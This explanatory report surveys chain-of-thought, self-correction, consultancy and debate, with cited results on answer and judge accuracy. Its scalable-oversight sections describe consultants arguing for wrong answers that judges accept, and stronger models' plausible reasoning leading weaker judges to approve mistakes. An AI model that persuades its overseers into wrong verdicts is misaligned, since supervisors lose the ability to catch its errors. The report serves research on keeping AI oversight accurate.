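# Debate, consultancy, self-correction and chain-of-thought as ways to improve a model's judgments

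## What the four methods do and how they are compared

A large language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so what the model writes or reads before answering can change its answer. Four methods build on this. With chain-of-thought, a model writes out its reasoning and then answers. With self-correction, it reviews and revises a draft of its own answer. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer before a judge, who may be a person or another, usually less capable, model. In debate, two or more models respond to one another's arguments, and a judge or a vote decides the answer. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) places chain-of-thought and self-correction among the techniques that use more computation when answering. Consultancy and the original form of debate come from research on how people could supervise AI systems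 more capable than themselves, which explains much about how researchers measure them.

### One question through all four methods

A shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts it by 20%. Is the price back where it began?

Suppose a model is asked whether a price that rises by 20% and is then cut by 20% returns to its original level. A model that answers directly, with no written reasoning, may say yes, because the two changes seem to cancel. With a chain-of-thought, the model might start from a price of 100, add 20% to reach 120, work out that 20% of 120 is 24, and arrive at 96. Writing helps because the figure 120 is already in the text when the model computes the second percentage. It can also hurt, because errors in the intermediate steps accumulate, as Ji and colleagues note. A model that wrote "20% of the price is 20" at the second step would finish at 100, and its written steps could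 make the wrong answer look well supported.

Self-correction starts from the direct answer. After the model answers yes, another prompt asks it to check its work. It recalculates the cut from 120 and changes its answer to no. Nobody has told it that the first answer was wrong, and its own draft is the only new material it has, so the review can fail. The model may repeat its mistake or change a correct 96 to 100.

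Consultancy adds a second party, a consultant who argues for an answer to the judge. Suppose a shop raises a price by a fifth and then lowers it by a fifth, and the consultant has to convince a judge who is shaky on percentages that the price is back where it started, which is wrong. The consultant argues that equal and opposite changes cancel out. When the judge asks what each fifth is a fifth of, the consultant replies "the price", which is true but hides the fact that the second fifth is taken from a higher price. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

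In a debate, an opponent replies that the second fifth is taken off 120, not 100, so the shop adds 20 and removes 24. The judge then only has to check that a fifth of 120 is 24, instead of solving the problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the method, bases its usefulness on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats this as an empirical claim, which may hold in one setting and fail in another. It holds for the price question because the error is in a single step that the judge can check, though the debate would not have helped if the opponent had made the same mistake.

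### Answer accuracy and judge accuracy

Chain-of-thought and self-correction are meant to raise answer accuracy, the share of questions for which a model's final answer is correct. Consultancy and debate before a judge are meant to raise judge accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge's verdict on someone else's answer is correct.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, one for a true statement and one for a false one. Half of the debaters were therefore always wrong, and only the judge's verdict could improve. Human judges without expertise picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. The starting figure is low because the researchers arranged for about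 half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. With a consultant arguing for one side instead, accuracy did not improve, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. When weaker language models judged, debate helped some and hurt others.

A method can also make answers more accurate without making the judge better at evaluating them, or the reverse. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied consultants that argued for the answer they favoured. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the consultant, the consultant favoured the right answer 84% of the time, and judges found it about equally convincing when it was wrong. A judge who always agreed with this consultant would score 84% but catch none of its errors. With a better consultant, the same judge could score 90% or 95% without judging any better. Conversely,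 when a critic exposes a bad answer and the judge rejects it, the verdict is right but the answer is still wrong.

A more skilled consultant can make judges less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes such a result from Khan and colleagues, whose consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. As the consultants became stronger, judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate.

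Improving the accuracy of a judge who knows less than the models being judged matters for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more, or can do more, than their supervisor. Developers train models partly on people's judgments of their answers. If the answers become too hard for people to check, some of those judgments will be wrong, and training will reward convincing errors. Kenton and colleagues define the goal as finding training procedures that use the growing abilities of AI to keep human feedback accurate. Irving and colleagues also designed debate for training, and they write that once training is over, the models can stop after stating their answers, without debating them. Most experiments so far skip the training and only measure verdicts, often with a weaker model standing in for the human supervisor. Kenton and colleagues call this a proxy. It is imperfect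 because a model trained for months to persuade a judge may argue quite differently from one that was only prompted to do so.

### Two kinds of debate

The word "debate" covers two procedures with different outputs. In the version of Irving and colleagues, here called judged debate, two models receive a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks a winner, and the game is zero-sum. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters chose to reveal. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. In a later variant, a proposer gives an answer and a critic can agree or disagree with it.

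*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method this report calls peer debate. Several copies of a model answer a question independently. Each then reads the others' answers and updates its own, and the cycle repeats. Most of the paper's tests used three copies and two rounds. There is no judge. Given the price question, two copies might answer "back where it began" and one "96%". After reading each other's answers, the two may accept the third's arithmetic, or the third may adopt the majority's answer. The researchers score the group's final answer, so peer debate belongs with chain-of-thought and self-correction as a way to raise answer accuracy.

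*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) distinguishes peer debate from judged debate and notes that peer debate is also called "multi-agent deliberation". Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) make the same distinction in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Results for peer debate are weak evidence about judged debate, because the peers have no weaker judge to inform.

| Method | Who speaks | What each party sees | Who decides | What is new |
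|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | One model | The question | The model | Nothing |
| Chain-of-thought | One model | The question and its own reasoning so far | The model | More computation |
| Self-correction | One model, two or more times | The question and its own draft | The model | More computation |
| Consultancy | One consultant; the judge may ask questions | Consultant: the question, sometimes a source text. Judge: the question and the consultant's case | The judge | One side's argument, and evidence if the judge lacks the source |
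| Judged debate | Two debaters, or a proposer and a critic | Debaters: as for the consultant, plus each other's earlier statements. Judge: the question and the arguments | The judge | A check by an opponent, and evidence if the judge lacks the source |
| Peer debate | Several models | The question and one another's answers | A vote | More computation, and other models' attempts |

The last column matters most for predicting when a method will help. In some of the tests by Kenton and colleagues, the debaters quoted from an article that the judge could not open, and a tool confirmed that the quotations were genuine. The judge therefore learned facts it had no other way to get. In their other tests everyone saw the same question, so the arguments could only draw attention to something the judge might have worked out alone. Adding more arguments also does not give the judge an independent check.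 Elasky and colleagues tried using two independent consultants instead of one on programming problems, but this did not close the gap with debate. They think the second consultant added advocacy but no verification.

### Direct answering as a baseline

Whether a method helps depends on what it is compared with, which is usually a direct answer. For answer accuracy, that means the same model answering without the method. For judge accuracy, it means the judge answering without help from the stronger model. Where a source text exists, Kenton and colleagues add an upper reference point, in which the judge reads the text itself. The unaided judge is an important baseline because debate can beat consultancy without making the judge any more accurate than it would be alone. Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is easy to beat when the experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong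 answer half the time.

A "direct" answer can also now include reasoning the user never sees, because reasoning models write a long chain-of-thought before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a short visible answer can use far more text than it displays. A one-word reply from such a model is therefore not a baseline without reasoning, and any comparison has to count the hidden text.

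### Tokens, and what a fair comparison has to hold equal

Text is counted in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. In English a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a 30-word chain-of-thought is roughly 40 tokens. Models read some tokens (the question, a source text, an opponent's argument) and write others, and writing a token takes more energy than reading one. *The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026) explains that a model processes all its input tokens in parallel but writes its output one token at a time, loading its weights from memory again for each. Ruf and Detyniecki tested two small models on efficient software, running one request at a time, and found that writing a token used 750 to 850 times as much energy as reading one. The gap is probably much smaller in a commercial service, which handles many requests together and shares the loading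 among them.

Anthropic and OpenAI both charge five times as much for the tokens a model writes as for those it reads. Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and OpenAI charges its enterprise customers $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Text that the model has recently read and stored is cheaper to read again, at $0.20 per million tokens from Anthropic and $1 from OpenAI. This discount matters in debate, where each party rereads a growing transcript. At Anthropic's prices, a debate with 2,000 tokens written and 10,000 read costs 8 cents for each, but the reading costs a fifth of a cent if all of it comes from storage.

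All of the methods write more tokens than a direct answer does, so a method that beats a direct answer may do no better than a simpler use of the same number of tokens. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested this in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* with 23 open models, most of them small, on arithmetic, school mathematics, academic questions and commonsense questions. A single answer was correct 80.4% of the time on average, and peer debate, with three copies of a model over three rounds, reached 84.4%. Debate in this form produces nine answers, and a simple majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model (self-consistency) reached 84.8%. The two methods wrote nearly the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total because the copies kept rereading one another's answers. The researchers deliberately chose models far from the frontier, because debate cannot improve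 a model that already gets everything right.

The simpler alternative to debate can also be one longer answer. On a set of hard exam questions in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), peer debate raised a Qwen model's score from 57.3% to 60.7% and used 17,401 tokens. When the model was prompted to work carefully and verify, a single answer scored 66.7% and used 619 tokens. *PACE* (2026) lists several other controlled studies in which the advantage of multiple agents shrinks or disappears at equal budgets.

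What to hold equal is itself a choice. Matching the tokens written treats reading as free. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, go to the other extreme and charge reading and writing to one fixed window. If the window holds *W* tokens, the question takes *q*, each message from another model takes *m* and fixed overhead takes *c*, then each of *n* debaters has

*g* = *W* − *q* − (*n* − 1)*m* − *c*

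tokens left in which to reason. With a window of 2,000, a question of 100, messages of 300 and no overhead, a model answering alone has 1,900 tokens. A model revising its own draft of 300 has 1,600, and each of five debaters has 700. This accounting suits a system with a hard limit on context. It is harsh on debate where the limit is money and reading is cheap.

The effect of letting a model write more can also be mistaken for the effect of a method. In *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered multiple-choice questions and then faced a challenge to its answer. When its reply was limited to 96 tokens, the challenge lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the same challenge on the same questions raised accuracy by 5.7 points, and the model corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers, up from 12.3% under the shorter limit.

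## Chain-of-thought: reasoning before answering or judging

### Why written steps help

A language model produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can use the results of earlier layers but not later ones, so the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do in sequence. Writing more tokens gets around this limit, because each new token becomes part of the input and goes through all the layers again.

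*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates an upper limit on how many simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, Google's Gemma 3 models can perform in sequence between one written token and the next. For the version with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the limit is 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text, or 11,662 for the longest text the model accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations. So a question that needs twice as many steps gets almost no extra sequential computation unless the model writes some of the steps down.

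Suppose a ball sits under one of three cups, and someone swaps pairs of cups fifty times. Where the ball goes at each swap depends on where it was before. A model has to trace all fifty swaps in a single pass if it answers at once, but if it writes down the ball's position after each swap, it only has to apply the next swap to the last position it wrote.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a general version of this for transformers, the design behind most language models. Without a chain-of-thought, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems that a shallow circuit can handle in parallel. With *T* written steps, it can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* logic gates can solve. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm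 of the input's length adds little. The gains on sequential problems are larger when the chain grows in proportion to the input's length, as it does when the model writes one position per swap.

These theorems describe what a transformer with the right parameters could compute, but training may not find those parameters. They also concern inputs that grow without bound. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculates that a related theorem would rule out single-pass success for one 7-billion-parameter model only when the prompt's token count has more than 10³⁴ digits. Only experiments can show whether this single-pass limit matters for ordinary questions.

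Kurtulush compared answers with and without a chain-of-thought on three models that do not reason by default. Each model answered the same questions twice, once with a limit of 32 tokens for most tasks and once with up to 2,048 tokens for a chain-of-thought. On school word problems, the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, got 54% right without a chain-of-thought when the solution took one to three calculations. It got 18% with four to six calculations and 7% with seven or more, although only 14 problems were that long. With a chain-of-thought, it got between 91% and 98% regardless of length. We would expect this pattern if a single pass lacks the sequential steps that longer problems need.

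### From prompting to reasoning models

Chain-of-thought began as a way of writing prompts. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) gave models a few examples with the reasoning written out, and the models then wrote similar reasoning for new questions. On one set of five tasks, accuracy rose on all five, by between 5 points (from 21.5% to 26.8%) and 72 points (from 5.8% to 77.5%). Models generally did much worse than this when they produced extra output without reasoning, or gave their reasoning after the answer. Kurtulush's experiment cannot separate the effect of more computation from that of having a place to write, because a model with 2,048 tokens gets both. The 2022 comparison suggests that extra tokens help little unless they contain useful steps and come before the answer.

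Ji and colleagues describe prompted chains as linear, with the model continuing from what it has written and seldom backtracking. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write longer chains in which they can drop one approach and try another. They learn this in training, usually on problems with checkable answers (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Reasoning Is Not Free*). The training typically rewards a correct final answer without checking the steps. A reasoning model can therefore reach a right answer through faulty reasoning (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026, *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*).

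Telling a reasoning model to "think step by step" is largely redundant, since it does so anyway. If anything, such models write too much. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes three-step problems that produce thirty steps of checking and rewording. There is little direct evidence on the effect of adding the instruction to a reasoning model. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites a drop of up to 36.3% on tasks from cognitive psychology with o1-preview. But the comparison was with a different model, GPT-4o, answering directly, so the drop is better evidence about reasoning on those tasks than about the instruction. The guide itself found that telling a model to "think hard" gave more consistent results than letting it decide how hard to think. Such an instruction can still change how much a model reasons if the model adjusts its own effort.

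### Which questions gain

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) combined a review of published results with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought gave large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Kurtulush found much the same in 2026. The table gives answer accuracy in per cent, without and with chain-of-thought.

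| Task | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| Knowledge questions (MMLU) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

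Memorised answers do not explain the gains in mathematics. When Kurtulush switched to word problems with new names and numbers, the gap between scores with and without a chain of thought was still 60 to 65 points. The small effect on knowledge questions is harder to interpret. Reasoning may not help a model recall a fact it doesn't remember. But the models already scored above 80% on school science without a chain, which left little room for improvement, and they could have seen the questions in training.

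On programming, chain-of-thought lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by almost 29 points and raised the 32-billion-parameter model's by 23. Kurtulush has no explanation for the loss. The "direct" condition also allowed 256 tokens here, since a program needs room, so the comparison is between writing code immediately and explaining it first.

The effect of reasoning also varies in studies of reasoning models. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) tested legal reasoning at three levels of difficulty. At the middle level, Qwen3 got 78.7% right with thinking and 30.0% without. At the hardest level, the scores were 34.0% and zero. Across models, though, longer chains did not mean better answers. At the middle level, GPT-5 got 92.1% right with 3,189 tokens, while Qwen3 used 9,596. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that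 more reasoning on mechanics problems increased token use from several dozen to a few thousand. It raised the overall success of two Gemma 4 models and gpt-oss-20b by 5% to 9%, but lowered it for some Qwen models.

### Self-consistency and the arithmetic of voting

A model can use extra tokens to make several attempts at a question instead of writing one long chain. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models that skipped their long chains but made several attempts usually beat the same models with long chains, at comparable token budgets. That study counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, which leaves open how to pick the right attempt. Self-consistency chooses an answer by vote.

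Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose each sample is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. With an odd number of samples *n*, the vote is right with probability

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples out of *n*. If *p* is 60% and *n* is three, all three samples are right 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4). The vote is therefore right 64.8% of the time, and with nine samples it is right 73.3% of the time.

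Voting favors the answer the model gives most often. If there are two possible answers and each sample is right only 40% of the time, taking the majority of nine votes lowers accuracy to 26.7%. With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. A model that gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time will usually be right after a vote, because its errors are split among the wrong answers.

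Samples from one model come from the same training and tend to fail on the same questions, so their errors are not independent and voting helps less than the simple formula predicts. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, so that a single answer is right 60% of the time on average. A majority vote over nine samples raises accuracy to 98% on the easier half but lowers it to 27% on the harder half. The average is 62.3%, far below the 73.3% that the simple formula gives. With many more votes, the average drops towards 50%, because the majority is almost always right on the easier half and almost always wrong on the harder half. If every sample gives the same answer, voting changes nothing.

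Voting over several samples improves accuracy much less than it would if the samples' errors were independent. In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, voting over nine samples added 4.4 points, while independent errors would have allowed a gain of about 18. Voting can also combine a judge's verdicts. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* with a small model, Qwen3-4B, with thinking turned off. On comparisons involving mathematics and code, voting over three verdicts tripled the computation and raised the judge's accuracy from 77.1% to 77.8%. With independent errors, accuracy would have reached about 87%.

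### A judge that reasons before its verdict

Letting the same judge think first worked far better, raising its accuracy on those comparisons to 96.1%. Jayarao and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen3, whose thinking mode can be switched on or off, so they could test the same model with and without thinking. The judge read a question and two responses and chose the better one. It saw every pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the response that came first. The table shows judge accuracy in per cent, without and with thinking. Guessing would give 50%.

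| Type of comparison | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
| Mathematics and code | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

The smallest model scored below 50% on hard chat and safety even with thinking. This was partly because 7% of its thinking verdicts on hard chat were not in the required format, but mostly because the model was too weak for the task. The largest model had almost no room to improve on ordinary chat. Thinking also made its verdicts more consistent. When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, it gave the same verdict 91.3% of the time with thinking, compared with 83.4% without.

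On safety, a written list of criteria (a rubric) improved judgments more than thinking did. The largest model reached 95.3% with a rubric and no thinking. Judging whether a refusal is appropriate means applying a policy, and a judge that does not know the policy cannot work it out by reasoning for longer.

Jayarao and colleagues report that thinking less than doubles total computation. That total includes reading the question and both responses, which takes the same computation with or without thinking. The computation the largest model used to write its text rose by a factor of 3.6 to 7.3, depending on the type of comparison. At commercial prices, the bill would rise by more than total computation but by less than the computation used for writing.

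Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with Qwen3 models on three sets of test cases. Thinking raised accuracy from 70.0% to 78.4% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 82.0% to 86.5% for the 4-billion model and from 82.2% to 87.9% for the 8-billion model. It took about 19 times as many tokens for the smallest model and a little over 6 times as many for the others. The non-thinking judges also wrote a short explanation before their verdict, so the study compares a little reasoning with a lot. The gains in mathematics and code were again the largest and took the fewest extra tokens. On safety and knowledge, thinking helped little and sometimes made the judge less accurate.

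Their examples show that thinking can improve or worsen a judge's decision. One problem was to count the factors of 7 in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. There are eight, one from each of the seven multiples of 7 and a second from 49. The non-thinking judge preferred a response that missed the extra factor, because its explanation was more detailed, while the thinking judge did the calculation and caught the mistake. On a medical question, the thinking judge rejected the better response because it treated a side issue about tuning forks as the main point.

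Reasoning does not reliably help where quality is less clear-cut than in mathematics. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare responses about images on one criterion at a time, such as accuracy or conciseness, and checked the verdicts against human annotators' verdicts. Judges trained to reason were no better at assessing the quality of another model's reasoning, and they were worse at noticing when one response won on one criterion and lost on another. Extra computation during judging helped OpenAI's o4-mini most clearly and had inconsistent effects on the other models.

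### Sending only some cases to a reasoning judge

If thinking helps on only some cases, a system could save tokens by using it selectively. Asking the judge to decide does not work, because when Zhang and colleagues asked their Qwen3 judges whether each case needed thinking, the judges classified more than 99% of cases as needing it.

They trained a separate router instead, a small neural network that receives a numerical summary of the question and the two responses and decides whether to switch thinking on. Write *z* for the case and *a* for the router's choice, with 1 for thinking and 0 for no thinking. Let *r*(*z*, *a*) be 1 if the resulting verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *c*(*z*, *a*) be its cost in tokens. Training then looks for the router that

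maximises E[*r*(*z*, *a*)] while keeping E[*c*(*z*, *a*)] ≤ *C*,

where E is the average over cases and *C* is the budget. A router trained on one mix of cases may do badly on another, so the researchers' method, called RACER, plans for the worst mix within a set distance of the training data. In practice, this means giving more weight during training to cases where the verdict is often wrong or the cost is high.

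In one test, the router chose between an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and a reasoning version of it. Compute figures are multiples of what the ordinary judge used.

| How the system chose | Judge accuracy | Token cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge every time | 67.3% | 1.00 |
| Random choice | 73.0% | 2.44 |
| Router, budget of 2 | 79.4% | 2.05 |
| Router, budget of 3 | 80.9% | 2.89 |
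| Reasoning judge every time | 79.9% | 4.12 |

With a budget of 3, the router beat the reasoning judge at 70% of its cost, which is possible because reasoning turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones. Most of the benefit comes from routing in general, since RACER was only about one point more accurate than the best of three existing routing methods on the Qwen3 judges. RACER also needs training data, here 40,000 comparisons with known answers, which may be hard to find for the questions people most want help judging.

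### A judge that reads another model's reasoning

The judges discussed so far did their own reasoning. A judge can also read the chain-of-thought of the model whose answer it is checking, which could make the answer easier to check. Tu and colleagues tested this with ten judge models and 500 questions from each of several datasets. They gave each judge a question and an answer, either with or without the chain-of-thought that had led to the answer, and had it indicate whether it was sure the answer was correct.

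Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of factual questions correctly. The same model, acting as judge, accepted 57.8% of those answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the chain of thought. Its accuracy as a judge fell from 58.2% to 33.2%. The study measures overconfidence as the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted, and this rose from 38.2% to 65.8%. Of the wrong answers alone, the judge accepted half without the chain and 86% with it. A chain can start from a mistake and still read well. When asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B considered 1957, the correct year, but then settled on 1958 as the "commonly accepted" date.

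On school mathematics, the same judge's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6% with the chain in view, largely because it accepted 99% of the answers and 94% of them were correct. On a set of harder problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its accuracy dropped from 67.9% to 57.9%.

Stronger judges were sometimes more accurate when they saw the chain of thought. On the factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. It accepted far fewer wrong answers, although it also rejected more right ones. But when a better model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the answers and reasoning, seeing the reasoning lowered Claude's accuracy from 90.0% to 55.8% and GPT-4o's from 88.0% to 51.6%. GPT-4o accepted about 17% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 87% with it. This is worrying for anyone who wants weaker models to supervise stronger ones, because a stronger model's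 mistakes are likely to come with equally plausible reasoning.

If a judge works through a problem itself and reaches a different answer, the disagreement is a warning that the original answer may be wrong. Disagreement is less likely when the judge follows someone else's steps, because it starts from the same premises and tends to reach the same answer. Such a judge is in a similar position to one in a consultancy, who hears only one side, although nobody wrote these chains to persuade. Using a separate judge did not help much either. In one test, Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its own answers right after giving them, and a separate Qwen3-8B judge accepted 61.7% when it read the chains and 53.7% when it did not. None of the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, so a judge that first solved the problem and then read the chain might do better.

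Tu and colleagues also tested what in the chains swayed the judges. They inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the chains, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, without changing the answers. GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of the answers with the original chains, 39.2% with the extra sentences at the end, and 18.4% with them at the beginning.

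## Self-correction: a model reviews and revises its own answer

A model that reviews its own draft may accept a wrong answer because the steps look sound, just as a judge may when reading another model's reasoning. It can also reject a right answer, so reviewing may lower accuracy.

### The loop of answer, feedback and revision

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes self-correction as a loop in which a single model writes an answer, gives feedback on it, and revises the answer using the feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. The feedback should identify a particular fault and suggest a change. The model repeats the last two steps until it finds nothing to change or reaches a limit, here four rounds. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to *N* one by one. In its feedback, it described this as slow and suggested the formula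 *N*(*N* + 1)/2, which it used in the next version.

The loop worked well for writing. When GPT-4 had to fit up to 30 given concepts into a sentence, its score rose from 15% to 45%. On school mathematics, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on mathematics was that everything looked good, although only about 75% of its first answers were right. It must therefore have approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers.

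A model can revise a wrong answer in three steps. It detects that something is wrong, locates the error and repairs it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measures these steps separately. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether a price of 100 that rises by 20% and then falls by 20% ends where it started. To correct itself this way, it would doubt the "yes", trace the error to the second percentage and recalculate the fall from 120. A model can also get the right answer without the first two steps, by solving the problem again from scratch.

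### When revision raises accuracy

Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *f* the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer, and *b* the chance that it breaks a right one. Accuracy after revision is

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

The first term is the share of answers that are right and stay right, and the second is the share that are wrong and that the model fixes. Subtracting *a* gives the change in accuracy, (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*. Revision therefore helps only if *a* is below *f*/(*f* + *b*).

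Suppose a model reviewing its own answers fixes 15% of the wrong ones and breaks 5% of the right ones. If it starts with 50 right answers out of 100, it fixes 7.5 and breaks 2.5, so accuracy rises to 55%. If it starts with 80, it fixes 3 and breaks 4, so accuracy falls to 79%. At a starting accuracy of 75%, the gains and losses cancel out. A more accurate model has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose, so it must break a much smaller share of its right answers to benefit from revision.

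Two results from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, show that the effect of revision depends on the model's initial accuracy. On school word problems, Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35.0% of its wrong answers and broke 19.1% of its right ones. On yes/no reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also fixed 35.0% and broke only 5.4%. Yet the smaller model gained 25.5 points and the larger one lost 1.1, because their initial accuracies were 17.4% and 89.3%. Much of the smaller model's gain may have come from a second chance to work through the problem. Kurtulush got 73.6% from a Llama-3.1-8B model on the same kind of problem with one chain-of-thought, well above the 43.0% that Zhang's model reached after revising.

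If the two rates stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards the break-even point. Write *a*\* for *f*/(*f* + *b*) and *a*₀ for the starting accuracy. After *t* rounds, accuracy is

*a*\* + (1 − *f* − *b*)ᵗ(*a*₀ − *a*\*).

If a model fixes 15% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones in each round, its accuracy moves a fifth of the way toward 75% each time. A model that starts at 50% goes to 55%, 59% and 62.2%, and one that starts at 80% goes to 79% and 78.2%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this result and compared it with five rounds of revision by eight models. The measured accuracies closely followed the predicted curves. In those tests the model saw only the question and its latest answer, which makes constant rates more plausible. In other settings the fix rate may fall after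 the first round because the remaining errors are harder.

The formula also implies that if the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, any fix rate above zero eventually brings accuracy to 100%.

### The 2023 tests without known answers

Some early experiments had inadvertently let the model revise only its wrong answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that the researchers had compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop once they matched. Under this rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on school word problems and from 75.8% to 89.7% on multiple-choice commonsense questions. The commonsense questions have five options, so under the same rule, guessing at random among the untried options would have raised the score nearly as much, from 75.8% to 87.9% in two rounds.

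Huang and colleagues then withheld the correct answers and let the models decide whether to change their own. The table gives answer accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Task | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Word problems | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Commonsense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | Word problems | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Commonsense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
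| Llama-2-70B | Word problems | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | Commonsense | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-3.5's steep drop on commonsense questions is partly due to the prompt, which told the model to find problems with its answer. The wrong options in that test are also plausible, so a model looking for an alternative easily finds one. But even with a gentler prompt that only asked for verification, Llama-2's accuracy fell to 58.0% on word problems after one round and to 24.0% on commonsense questions.

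They also found a flaw in the writing test from *Self-Refine*. A fair test of revision has to give the first attempt the same instructions, but the first prompt did not clearly require the text to include all the given concepts, while the feedback prompt checked for missing ones. With the original prompts, revision raised GPT-3.5's score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt asked for all the concepts, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

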